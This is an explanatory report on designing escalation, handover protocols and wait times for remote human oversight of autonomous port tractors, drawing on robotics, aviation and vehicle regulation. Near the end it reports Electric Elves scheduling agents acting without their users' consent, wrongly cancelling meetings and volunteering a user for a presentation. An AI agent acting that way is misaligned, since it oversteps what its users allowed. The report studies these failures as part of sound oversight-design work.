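Moving obstacles require a wider boundary. Someone walking towards the tractor at 1.5 m/s covers about 3.5 metres during the 0.3-second delay and the 2-second stop, so the boundary moves out to 10 metres. The method in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) repeatedly computes every position that the vehicle and a moving opponent could reach over a short period. If the two regions overlap, the safety controller takes over.

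These calculations are only as accurate as their assumptions. If rain cuts the tractor's braking to 1.5 m/s², it needs 8.3 metres to stop and a boundary of 9.8 metres even for a stationary obstacle. A monitor still using 6.5 metres would switch too late. The port could assume wet ground all year, but tractors would then stop unnecessarily on dry days. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in switching rules that engineers compute in advance. These rules need little computation at run time, but they depend on the accuracy of the underlying proofs and become overcautious when those proofs are restrictive.

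Another option is to check the backup plan during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that such checks can replace advance proof that the backup controller is safe. In one of its case studies, the system prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the neural-network controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

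*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) guarantees safety only if the monitor and the trusted controller both execute correctly, which is a good reason not to run them on the same computer as the driving software. Even when both work, the monitor won't brake for a person the sensors fail to detect.

### Asking for help when the software is unsure

A tractor can measure its distance from an obstacle, but uncertainty is harder to measure. A rule such as "call a human if confidence falls below 80%" has no known failure rate, because a language model may assign 95% confidence to a wrong answer. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, sets the threshold using past cases with known answers.

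Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied conformal prediction to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. In one example, a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model lists possible next steps and scores each one. The robot acts if only one option passes a set threshold, and asks a person if several do.

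Ren and colleagues calibrated the threshold on 400 scenarios. For each one, they subtracted the model's score for the correct option from 1, so a larger result means the model gave the correct option less support. For a 95% target, the basic method sorts the 400 results from smallest to largest and takes the 381st (401 × 0.95, rounded up). If that result is 0.80, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − 0.80 = 0.20. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal one 0.35, both pass and the robot asks for help. If they score 0.90 and 0.06, only the plastic bowl passes and the robot goes ahead with it.

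If a new scenario comes from the same source as the 400, its result is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The robot drops the correct option only if the result lands above place 381, which happens at most 20 times in 401, or about 5% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, although the robot will then usually ask more questions. Ren and colleagues tightened the threshold slightly to allow for an unlucky set of calibration cases. They reported that their method needed 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with.

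A 95% success rate at each step is not enough for a long task, because ten independent steps would all succeed only about 60% of the time. Ren and colleagues therefore scored each task by its weakest correct step, so the guarantee covered the whole task. The guarantee holds only if the person answers correctly, which the remote agent in the Waymo school bus case did not.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all cases, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If dangerous scenes make up 2% of a tractor's work, the tractor could get every one of them wrong and still meet a 95% target.

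#### How often the newer systems ask

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, object that the 2023 method assumes the robot can carry out whichever plan the person picks. Their system adds a "none of the above" option. The robot asks a question if several actions look suitable and requests physical intervention if only "none of the above" remains. The port needs the same distinction, because any operator with a clear picture can identify a tarpaulin, but a tractor that can't get past the tarpaulin needs someone authorised to drive.

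Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (*CoFineLLM*, 2025) tried to reduce the number of questions by penalising a language model during training when it left a wrong option on the list beside the right one. They compared this method with ordinary fine-tuning, using tasks in a simulated grid world.

| Target success rate | Steps needing help, ordinary fine-tuning | Steps needing help, CoFineLLM |
|---|---|---|
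| 85% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| 95% | 12.7% | 9.7% |
| 96% | 14.4% | 13.3% |

Their method helped at every level, but the advantage shrank as the target rose. Even the better rates would overwhelm a control room. Together, the 40 tractors make four decisions a second, or 14,400 an hour, so a 9.7% request rate would produce about 1,400 calls an hour. One operator can handle 20 calls an hour, which is 0.14% of decisions. A step in a grid world isn't the same as a tractor's decision, but the gap is so large that the port should apply this trigger only to a few kinds of decision.

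Robots that control their own movements can request help much more often. Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained a predictor to estimate how far a simulated robot arm's next action would differ from an expert's. With one of their three models, the robot requested help at 42–66% of decision points, depending on the tasks. On the hardest set, it requested help at 66% of decision points but completed only 43% of tasks, against a target of 40%. The "expert" was another trained controller, so the experiment didn't measure how people would cope with so many requests.

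Choosing when to ask for help raised that model's average success rate across the four sets of tasks to 72.0%, from 65.5% when it requested the same amount of help at random moments.

#### Why the guarantee weakens

The counting argument fails when new cases don't resemble the calibration cases. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) tested this with a warning system designed to miss 5% of failures. Its miss rate stayed near 5% when the mix of failures changed, as long as every type had appeared in the original data. When one type was missing, the miss rate rose significantly as that type became more common.

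The robot can cause the change itself. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) explains that people adjust their movements to a robot, so changing the robot's plan can invalidate a guarantee based on their earlier movements. At the port, workers who learn that tractors always stop might start crossing closer in front of them.

A memory update can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues' robot stores the expert's corrections and uses them later, so its actions change without retraining. The team therefore recalibrated the threshold on fresh cases after each update. A port that lets its tractors learn from operators' answers should do the same and treat each update as a system change.

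Drift doesn't always cause failures. Wang and colleagues tested their model on 80 missions with unfamiliar objects and layouts without recalibrating, and it still exceeded its 95% target. But the test was small and used the same four types of task, so it offers little assurance about larger changes.

### Why most alarms can be false

Rare hazards create another problem. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is hazardous, and a detector catches 95% of hazardous runs but also flags 5% of safe ones. In 100,000 runs:

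- 100 runs are hazardous, and the detector flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 runs are safe, and the detector flags 4,995 of them.
- Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, which is about 1.9%.

If the tractors make 240 runs an hour, the control room gets about 12 false alarms an hour and one real alarm every four and a half hours. At 3 minutes each, the false alarms add 36 minutes of work an hour to the existing 60 minutes of calls.

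Catching more hazards barely improves the proportion of real alarms, because nearly all the alarms come from safe runs. Even if a detector caught every hazard, only 2% of its alarms would be real. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% would make about half the alarms real. Requiring a second, equally good detector to agree would raise the proportion of real alarms from 1.9% to about 27%, but the system would miss about 10 hazards instead of 5. This calculation assumes that the detectors fail independently, but two cameras behind the same dirty window don't.

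False alarms at this rate can defeat the detector's purpose. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists alert overload among the ways a monitor can fail. An operator who assumed every alarm was false would be right about 98% of the time, and so would be strongly tempted to stop checking.

The port's operators will usually be dealing with another tractor when an alarm arrives. Each alarm should therefore include a picture so they can check it quickly, and weak signals should slow the tractor without alerting an operator.

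### A fallback ladder

A tractor also needs instructions for the time before anybody answers. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, a proposal for governing commercial robots, set out five steps that a robot must follow after any exception:

1. Secure any objects it is holding.
2. Announce its status.
3. Withdraw to a safe position.
4. Notify the responsible person.
5. Wait for that person to intervene.

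The ladder is obligatory. Skipping it counts against the robot's record even if the problem resolves itself. This is sensible, because a lucky outcome doesn't show that the robot behaved safely. ARC also links incidents to automatic consequences. The site logs a minor deviation, but a near miss or minor injury suspends the robot's permission to work. An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes the permission and requires a report.

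Eide and Holt present all this as a proposal that has not yet been peer reviewed, and they report no trials of the ladder. The order of its steps would also cause problems at the port. A tractor with a failed camera shouldn't withdraw, because it can't check that the way is clear. There is also no reason for the tractor to finish withdrawing before it notifies an operator, who might see a hazard it has missed. The port would do better to have tractors notify an operator immediately and withdraw only if their sensors are working.

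### Conditions that a good score cannot outweigh

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes stricter escalation rules for AI agents, called Runtime Assurance Contracts. Before a consequential act, the agent must pass a series of checks, or "gates". The act must be within the agent's limits, its information must be current, its records must be complete, and the component doing the work must be suitable. No earlier failure can remain unresolved, and if the act needs a qualified reviewer, one must be available in time. A single failed or unknown result blocks the act. Depending on the gate, the agent must then retry, switch to another component, escalate, hold in a safe state or stop.

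The alternative is to add up risk scores. Suppose the port gives 0.45 points for a failed camera, 0.30 for an outdated map and 0.25 for an overdue brake test, and stops a tractor at 0.6 points. A tractor whose only problem is a failed camera may then keep driving. Zabolotnii took these weights and this threshold from a software vendor's published example, and proved that for yes-or-no signals a score matches the gates only if the threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. Any one problem is then enough to stop the tractor, as it would be with gates.

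Two other rules would suit the port well. If no reviewer is available in time, the agent must hold or stop, and it may never treat silence as approval. An approval lapses if the relevant information, rules or software change before the agent acts. For example, if a supervisor approves a reversing manoeuvre and somebody then parks behind the tractor, the tractor must request approval again.

Zabolotnii tested the rules on made-up software tasks, never on a robot. In 174 cases, the gates let through none of the 63 actions they should have blocked, while the vendor's example score let through 56. However, Zabolotnii had improved the detectors after a first run on the same cases. Another AI model then wrote 124 new cases without access to the gates, and the gates let through 35 of the 79 faulty actions. Some of those were outside what the detectors were meant to catch, but with them excluded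 the gates still missed 16 of 62. A well-tuned score missed the same ones, since neither method can respond to a fault that no detector catches.

The rule for an absent reviewer has been tested even less. It came up in a few hand-written examples that already included the expected answers, but not in the later test with 24 simulated episodes. The rule is still sensible, but there is no evidence yet about how it works in a busy control room.

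*Think Before You Act* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and has the agent itself consult written rules before each consequential act, then proceed, correct itself or escalate. A language model can apply rules written in ordinary language to situations that no programmed check covers. But the paper acknowledges that the model can answer the same question differently on different runs, which is unacceptable for a mandatory trigger. The port could let such a model make extra calls for help, but not cancel a call that a fixed rule requires.

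### A trigger table for the tractors

The port's thresholds and time limits below are illustrative. Setting the limits properly means comparing the consequences of waiting for a human with those of acting alone.

| Trigger | Measured condition | What the tractor does at once | Who must respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision danger | Stationary obstacle within 6.5 m at full speed on dry ground, or 10 m for a person walking towards it | Brakes | Remote operator, after the stop |
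| Leaving the operating domain | Visibility below 50 m | Slows to 1 m/s and heads for the nearest bay | Remote operator, within 1 minute |
| Fault | No valid brake or obstacle-sensor signal for 0.2 seconds | Stops where it is | Supervisor, who sends ground staff |
| Lost link | No control-room message for 2 seconds | Leaves any crane lane or emergency road, then stops | Supervisor, alerted by the control room's own monitor |
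| High uncertainty | More than one explanation of an obstacle passes the threshold | Waits at a standstill | Remote operator, within 2 minutes |
| High-consequence act | Route leaves the mapped lanes | Waits for approval | Remote operator, before the tractor moves |
| Missed check-in | No progress for 90 seconds and no reported reason | Stops and flashes its lights | Remote operator, within 2 minutes |
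| Absent operator | No steering, speed or "still here" input for 1 second during remote driving | Brakes | Supervisor, who assigns another operator |
| System change | Software, calibration or learned data differs from the approved record | Stays in the depot | Supervisor, after an engineer's check |

If a remote operator misses a time limit, the call goes to the supervisor and the tractor keeps holding. When two triggers fire together, the more restrictive response applies. A tractor that loses its link on the ambulance road can normally drive clear before stopping. If its obstacle sensor has failed as well, it must stop on the road, because it can't detect anyone in its way. The supervisor then has to send someone to move it, so the control room's link monitor should show where each tractor was when contact ended.

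## Writing the transfer of control as a protocol

A trigger starts a call for help but doesn't determine who is driving. Suppose a tractor at a port stops in front of an obstacle and requests a driver. A remote operator moves the joystick to test it just as the tractor's software finds a way around, so both send steering commands to the same wheels. To prevent this, the port needs a protocol, a fixed sequence of messages that establishes who is in control at every moment, even when a message is lost.

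Pilots have a spoken protocol for the same purpose. In the version US flight instructors teach, the pilot who is flying says "you have the flight controls", the other replies "I have the flight controls", and the first repeats "you have the flight controls". The first pilot keeps flying until the reply comes, so someone is always controlling the aircraft. The repetition confirms that the first pilot heard the reply and has let go.

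The exchange between pilots has no time limit because it hardly needs one. The pilots sit side by side, and if the second doesn't answer, the first keeps flying. A tractor that has requested a driver may be unable to continue, and the operator may be on another call, so its protocol also has to cover what happens if the operator doesn't answer.

### Six states

A state machine is a list of the conditions a system can be in and the permitted moves between them. In the *automatic* state, the tractor's driving software is in control. It stays in control during *takeover requested*, but keeps the tractor at rest while it waits for a driver. During *human control*, a remote operator steers and brakes. The operator keeps control during *return offered*, when the tractor has checked that it can drive again and offers to resume. In *fallback*, a simple backup controller takes the tractor to a safe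 place, and in *stopped*, the same controller holds the brakes on.

Remote assistance doesn't change the state, so the tractor stays in automatic while an operator identifies a tarpaulin. Collision braking works in every state and doesn't change who is in control, since it can only slow the tractor down.

All the times below are illustrative. The 30-second limit is a placeholder until the port has calculated how long a tractor should wait.

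| Change of state | Who starts it | Condition | Acknowledgement | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic → takeover requested | The tractor, or the supervisor assigning an operator | The tractor is at rest and needs a driver | The operator's console confirms receipt | 2 s |
| Takeover requested → human control | The assigned operator | Live video, and controls in neutral | The operator accepts and the tractor confirms | 30 s from the request |
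| Takeover requested → fallback | The tractor | No receipt or no acceptance in time | Alarm to the supervisor | At once |
| Human control → return offered | The tractor | At rest, with its self-check passed | Tone and message on the console | None |
| Return offered → automatic | The operator | The video shows a clear route | The operator presses "return" and the tractor confirms | 15 s |
| Return offered → human control | The tractor | The operator hasn't pressed "return" in time | The console shows that the offer has lapsed | At once |
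| Human control or return offered → fallback | The tractor | No operator input for 1 s | Alarm to the supervisor | At once |
| Automatic → fallback | The tractor | A fault, or no control-room message for 2 s | Alarm to the supervisor | At once |
| Fallback → stopped | The tractor | At rest with the brakes on | The tractor reports its position if the link works | 60 s, then it brakes wherever it is |
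| Any state → stopped | Anyone on site | Somebody presses a stop button | Hazard lights | At once |
| Stopped → automatic | The supervisor | Cause cleared, and a ground worker reports the area clear | The tractor passes a self-check and sounds its horn | None |

The table has to satisfy four rules:

1. Exactly one controller has the tractor at any time.
2. Control passes to a person or to the driving software only after that party has accepted it.
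3. Every takeover request ends in acceptance or fallback.
4. The tractor never returns to automatic control without a deliberate act by a person.

The backup controller is exempt from the second rule. It is on the tractor and tests itself continuously, so it can take over without waiting for anyone's agreement. Unlike the other rules, which forbid things, the third rule requires something to happen. Without it, a tractor that requested a driver and then waited forever would pass every check.

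The condition about neutral controls prevents a lurch when control transfers. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar condition for a robot that tightens bolts on pipe joints. An operator can take over by moving a hand-held stylus, but connects it to the robot only when it points the same way as the tip of the tool.

### Three runs through the table

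Grain from a burst container has covered the lane markings ahead of tractor 17, which stops and requests a driver. The request includes a number, a reason and a picture, and the console confirms receipt 0.2 seconds later. After 14 seconds the operator has studied the video, put her controls in neutral and pressed "accept". The tractor checks that the request is still open and that she is the assigned operator, switches to human control and sends a confirmation. Her screen does not show that she is driving until the confirmation arrives. She drives the tractor 30 metres round the grain at the 2 m/s limit, which takes about 15 seconds, and stops. The tractor finds the markings again and offers to resume. She checks the route and presses "return".

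Now suppose the operator is busy with another tractor. At 30 seconds, tractor 17 enters fallback and the supervisor's alarm sounds. The backup controller detects an empty bay 15 metres away on the near side of the grain, drives there at 1 m/s and stops at about 45 seconds. If the operator presses "accept" at 40 seconds, the tractor rejects it. This will irritate operators, but the tractor has already left the place shown in the picture she studied.

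In the last run, the link fails while the operator is driving at 2 m/s. The tractor travels 2 metres during 1 second without input, then brakes to a halt in another 2² ÷ (2 × 2.5) = 0.8 metres. After 2 seconds it treats the link as lost. It would normally then leave the crane lane, but it had requested a driver because it couldn't follow the lane, so it moves only if it can detect a clear bay. The console replaces the frozen video with a "control lost" message. If the link returns after 5 seconds with the joystick still pushed forward, the tractor ignores it, because the operator's control ended when the tractor entered fallback.

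When Pagliara and colleagues' robot loses its link, it instead keeps following the last reference it received. That is reasonable for an arm whose last reference was a position, since the arm settles there, but a tractor that kept following its last speed command would keep driving with nobody steering.

### The same problem at 130 km/h

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out what a car must do when it needs the driver to take over on a motorway, where it can't stop in its lane while it waits for a response. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate within a lane at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and physically separate oncoming traffic. The driver may stop driving but must be ready to resume. The regulation has been in force since January 2021, and United Nations treaty records list 57 parties and several amendments up to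 January 2026. The times below come from the version that took effect in January 2023.

A transition demand is the system's formal request that the driver take over. For a planned event, such as reaching the driver's highway exit, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event.

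| Time from the start of the demand | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car shows a visual warning and adds sound, vibration or both. Its screens stop showing anything unrelated to driving. It keeps driving. |
| 4 s at the latest | The warning intensifies and must include one the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary. |
| 10 s at the earliest | If the driver hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, with hazard lights on and braking that normally aims not to exceed 4 m/s². |
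| At standstill | The system switches off. The car stays put until somebody drives it, and the system can't restart until the next engine start. |

The car may start the manoeuvre immediately if there is a severe failure. Otherwise, a car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 metres during the ten seconds and needs at least another 163 metres to stop. Unless it slows down first, it should therefore issue a demand at least 524 metres before a planned exit.

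The car must also check beforehand that the driver could respond to a transition demand. It issues one if the driver unbuckles the belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It also monitors signs that the driver is available, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, and must have detected each of at least two signs within the last 30 seconds. If it hasn't, it gives a warning, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue a transition demand. A driver who falls asleep might therefore travel for 30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds, or nearly 2 kilometres at full speed, before the car begins to stop. This is less alarming than it sounds because the system is still driving throughout.

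In a cockpit, the second pilot accepts control by speaking, whereas the driver of the car can accept it by taking hold of the wheel while a camera confirms that they are looking at the road or the mirrors, or that their head is turned towards the driving task. A warning signal then shows that the system is off, which serves the same purpose as the first pilot's repetition. Emergency braking stays on, but the car must not switch to a lesser form of continuous steering or speed control at that point, because a driver who felt the wheel still turning might think the handover hadn't happened.

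The regulation departs from the port's first rule in one case. If a driver brakes hard without holding the wheel, the driver's braking prevails but the system keeps steering and issues a transition demand, so the car has two controllers for a few seconds. The system keeps steering because otherwise a startled driver who stamped on the brake would leave nobody steering. The tractors can follow the stricter rule because the operator takes over only when the tractor is stopped and always receives control of steering and speed together.

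### The 2026 regulation on automated driving

Regulation 157 covers one motorway function. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum, WP.29, adopted a much broader text on automated driving systems, draft Regulation No. 185. It covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light four-wheelers.

The draft regulation is not yet in force. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect in late January 2027 for countries that haven't objected or opted out. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had given an earlier date, reporting in June that the rules would take effect in about a month.

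The regulation is closely related to a global technical regulation (GTR) for countries that use a different approval system. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an overview by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains the GTR's two classes of driving feature. One class requires a fallback user, a person who must resume control on request. The system must verify that this person is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or the person doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' term for a minimal risk condition. The other class operates without a fallback user, so the vehicle must always reach that condition by itself.

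GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a correction that SAE, the engineering standards body, proposed to the draft guidance. An earlier version had implied that vehicles with no fallback user could meet a lower standard for where they stop. SAE's wording requires features with or without a fallback user to aim for a safe place that complies with traffic rules after leaving their operating domain. Stopping in the traffic lane because nobody is there to help would fall short of that aim.

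The new approach relies less on fixed numbers such as 4 and 10 seconds. According to a meeting report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the drafts depend more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service than on pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument with evidence, and Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes its target as a system at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer can therefore adapt the waiting time to a slow bus or a fast car, but an inspector has to judge whether 12 seconds, for example, is enough, instead of checking it against a set number as under Regulation 157.

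Drafters revised the fallback requirements again shortly before the vote (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), so a manufacturer should work from the adopted text rather than commentary published in the spring.

### Air France 447 and mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when a person believes a machine is in one state but it is in another. The crash of Air France flight 447 shows how this confusion can follow a handover that seemed to go smoothly.

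On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected with an alarm but no advance request for the pilots to take over. Within about a second the pilot in the right-hand seat announced that he had the controls, and his colleague acknowledged it. The flight computers had also switched to a mode that no longer prevented a stall, in which the wings lose much of their lift. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, slowed and stalled. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

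The A330's two control sticks have no mechanical link, so one doesn't move when a pilot moves the other. If both pilots use their sticks, the computers add the inputs, unless one pilot presses a button to take priority. About a minute and a half after the disconnection, the left-seat pilot announced that he was taking control and pressed his button. The right-seat pilot took priority back almost immediately without saying so. Less than a minute before impact, he mentioned that he had been pulling his stick fully back for some time, and the captain, who had returned from his rest, told him not to climb.

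The French accident investigators, the BEA, concluded in 2012 that the crew never recognised the stall. They attributed the accident to a sequence that included the pilot's inappropriate inputs after the disconnection and the crew's failure to connect the missing speed readings with the right procedure. They also cited surprise, a breakdown in teamwork, too little training in flying by hand at high altitude, and the difficulty of recognising the change in the computers' protections. The stall warning also misled the crew, because it stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected it, and could sound again when a pilot correctly lowered the nose. The investigators did not list the unlinked sticks as a cause, although they made it harder for one pilot to notice what the other was doing.

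The port can draw three precautions from this. The tractor should never add two operators' commands together, and an operator who wants control back should have to go through the table again. Every console that shows a tractor should display the name of whoever is driving it. When control passes to an operator, the screen should list any protection that is switched off, such as the collision braking that the supervisor may suspend for one movement.

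Mode confusion can also occur when a driver hands control to the system, if the driver presses the button for automatic driving, wrongly assumes it has worked and lets go of the wheel. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft GTR, quotes a requirement for immediate feedback on whether an attempt to activate a feature has succeeded.

### Checking the protocol by computer

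A model checker is a program that explores every order of events a transition table allows, including the unusual ones that people reading the table tend not to imagine. The engineer supplies the states, the permitted moves and the rules, and the program either proves that no sequence breaks a rule or prints one that does, called a counterexample.

The port's table fails such a check. If a ground worker presses the stop button while tractor 17 is waiting for a driver, the tractor goes straight to stopped and its request ends in neither acceptance nor fallback, which breaks the third rule. The tractor behaves correctly here, so the port should change the rule to allow for an emergency stop. It should also cancel the request on the operator's console, which would otherwise keep ringing for a tractor that can't accept a driver.

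A more dangerous error would appear if the console showed "driving" as soon as the operator pressed "accept":

1. The operator presses "accept" 29.9 seconds after the request, and her screen shows that she is driving.
2. The message takes 0.2 seconds to arrive.
3. At 30 seconds the tractor enters fallback and starts towards the bay.
4. At 30.1 seconds the acceptance arrives, and the tractor rejects it.

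The operator now believes she is driving the tractor, but it is moving under its own control. A test team could run the system for months without hitting that tenth of a second. The table avoids the error by making the console wait for the tractor's confirmation.

If a link can lose messages, no sequence of messages can guarantee that the tractor and the console always agree on who is in control. The sender of the last message cannot confirm that it arrived, and an additional acknowledgement would itself be unconfirmed. The port can keep any disagreement short by letting only the tractor determine who is in control and having the console stop showing "driving" after 1 second without a message from the tractor.

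One tractor is easy to check because its six states, three console displays, 31 timer values and two link states (up or down) give only 6 × 3 × 31 × 2 = 1,116 combinations. Forty tractors together would have 1,116⁴⁰, or about 10¹²², which is too many for any computer to check one by one. Engineers therefore check the parts separately, then prove that the parts will work together if each meets its specification.

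#### An automated copilot

*Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a simulated air taxi. Its automated copilot compares position readings from GPS, a laser sensor and a motion sensor. When GPS becomes unreliable between tall buildings, the copilot reports this and recommends another sensor, but it may switch only if the pilot agrees. In a second scenario, the pilot finds a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and abandons the landing, and the copilot proposes alternatives.

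The researchers first wrote down what the copilot and the pilot must each do, and proved that if both met those requirements, the pair would have nine desired properties, including that the active sensor doesn't change if the pilot disagrees. They then translated the copilot's actual rules into the language of a model checker and ran 50 queries, some of which took up to 140 steps.

This work, together with simulation, exposed nine errors, five of them in the copilot's design. The copilot had no rule for the pilot's agreement or disagreement, because another program was handling the pilot's answer. It also missed the pilot's choice of a new landing site and never cleared the "abort" flag after an abandoned landing. The error most relevant to a handover was that it could recommend a sensor without checking that the sensor was reliable. The equivalent at the port would be transferring a tractor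 to an operator whose video has frozen.

The remaining errors were in the requirements and in the translation program. One wrongly declared variable made every property pass, including those that should have failed. A port that commissions such a proof should therefore ask the engineers to put a known fault into the model and show that the checker finds it.

### What the proof assumes about people

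Bhattacharyya and colleagues included the pilot in their model and assumed that the pilot always answers an alert about an unreliable sensor. They acknowledged that nobody can impose requirements on a human the way they can on a component. They left late and missing answers, the cases that matter most for an override protocol, to future work.

The port can do better by modelling an operator who might do anything, including accepting late, pressing a button twice or walking away. If the rules hold for that operator, they hold for any real one. But they guarantee only an orderly transfer, not that the operator will then steer round the grain without hitting a crane, because the model places no limits on how the operator steers.

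The handover on Flight 447 would have passed the port's test for a valid takeover, even though the pilot taking control did not understand what the aircraft was doing. He accepted control aloud, his colleague acknowledged it, and for the next minute and a half there was little doubt about who was supposed to be flying. The camera in a Regulation 157 car has the same limitation as the port's test, since it can confirm that a driver is looking at the road but not that the driver has noticed the lorry ahead braking.

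People also adapt to a protocol in ways its designers didn't model. An operator handling one call might accept a second just to silence the alarm, then finish the first. If the operator's hand was resting on the joystick, the console would keep sending input, and the second tractor would stay under human control with nobody watching its video, even though every rule in the table still held. The port could require the operator to mark the obstacle on the picture before accepting, which is harder to do without looking, but this would use up some of the 30 seconds.

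## Calculating how long to wait for a human

The port's protocol gives a remote operator 30 seconds to accept control of a stopped tractor, but that figure was a placeholder. To replace it, the port needs to know what an operator's help is worth, what a call costs, and how quickly the cost of waiting grows. The simplest calculation leaves out the wait and determines only whether to call.

### When a question is worth its cost

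Suppose a tractor can't tell whether the object in its lane is an empty sack that it may drive over. If it decides alone, it will be wrong with probability p. An operator would be wrong with probability q. A wrong decision costs L, and a question costs c, which covers the operator's time and the interruption. Deciding alone then costs pL on average, and asking costs qL + c, so the tractor should ask when

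p > q + c/L

For example, if q = 0.02, c = €20 and L = €1,000, the threshold is 0.02 + 20/1,000 = 0.04. For a tractor with a 3% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is €30 if it decides alone and €40 if it asks, so it should decide alone. At 6%, the expected loss from deciding alone rises to €60 but asking still loses €40, so it should ask.

A more serious mistake lowers the threshold, but never below q. If a mistake cost €100,000, the tractor should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2.02%. If the tractor is less likely to be wrong than the operator, it shouldn't ask, because following the operator's answer would make a mistake more likely.

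People also sometimes reply that they can't tell. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, included such replies in a study of a simulated robot arm that had failed at a task and had to choose a repair. If a fraction u of answers are no help, the robot sometimes incurs the penalty for asking and still has to decide alone, which raises the threshold to (q + c/L) ÷ (1 − u). In their main case, the penalty was 10 units for a wrong repair and 3 for a question, and the simulated human was wrong 5% of the time and unhelpful 15% of the time. The robot should then ask if the chance that its diagnosis is wrong exceeds (0.05 + 0.3) ÷ 0.85 = 41%. If the penalty for a question is 6 units, the threshold rises to 76%, and at 10 units the robot should never ask.

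Checking another sensor may take less time than consulting a person. When a robot arm dropped an object, a classifier using the arm's force readings identified the cause 99% of the time, but no classifier using camera images did better than 55%. A tractor should likewise check any other sensor that could resolve its uncertainty before it interrupts an operator.

### What went wrong with a five-minute time-out

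The one-step rule assumes that the person answers immediately. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes Electric Elves, an office system whose users did not always do so. About ten members of a research group at the University of Southern California each had a software agent called Friday. The agents rescheduled meetings, found speakers and ordered lunch, and they contacted their users through a workstation or a handheld device.

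In the first version, each Friday learned from its user's past choices what to do and when to ask. If it asked and got no reply, it waited indefinitely while the other people sat in the meeting room. The developers added a time-out, so that after five minutes without an answer Friday acted alone. This helped, but there were still some dramatic failures:

- A time-out forced one Friday to make a choice, and it wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.
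- Another volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give. It had generalised from too few examples, and it acted on them when the time-out expired.
- A third wrongly cancelled a meeting with the division director, again by overgeneralising.
- A fourth delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everybody else.

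Only the first two failures involved the time-out. The other two came from how the agents made decisions, so a longer wait would not have prevented them.

Five minutes was also the wrong limit for most situations. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at a workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If a reply is equally likely at every moment, the chance of getting one within five minutes is 63% at the workstation, 8% on the handheld, and less than 0.2% for the presentation. In the last two cases, the time-out in effect let Friday decide after a short delay.

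### Planning what to do if nobody answers

Scerri and colleagues replaced the time-out with "transfer-of-control strategies", which are sequences planned in advance, such as "ask the user, wait, then act alone". They compared strategies using a model of how good each party's decision is likely to be, how likely a reply is at each moment, how much harm waiting does, and what the agent can do to gain more time.

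Buying time means changing the plan so that waiting does less harm. Friday could postpone a meeting by 15 minutes, at some inconvenience to the others, and a tractor can pull out of a crane lane before it calls. This helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because the extra time is hardly needed if the person will probably answer in a moment anyway, and is wasted if they are unlikely to answer at all.

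The table gives the model's estimates of each strategy's value in three situations, where higher is better.

| Situation | Act alone | Ask and wait indefinitely | Ask, then act alone | Ask, postpone, then act alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, active participant in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, active participant away from the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
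| Large meeting, passive participant away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

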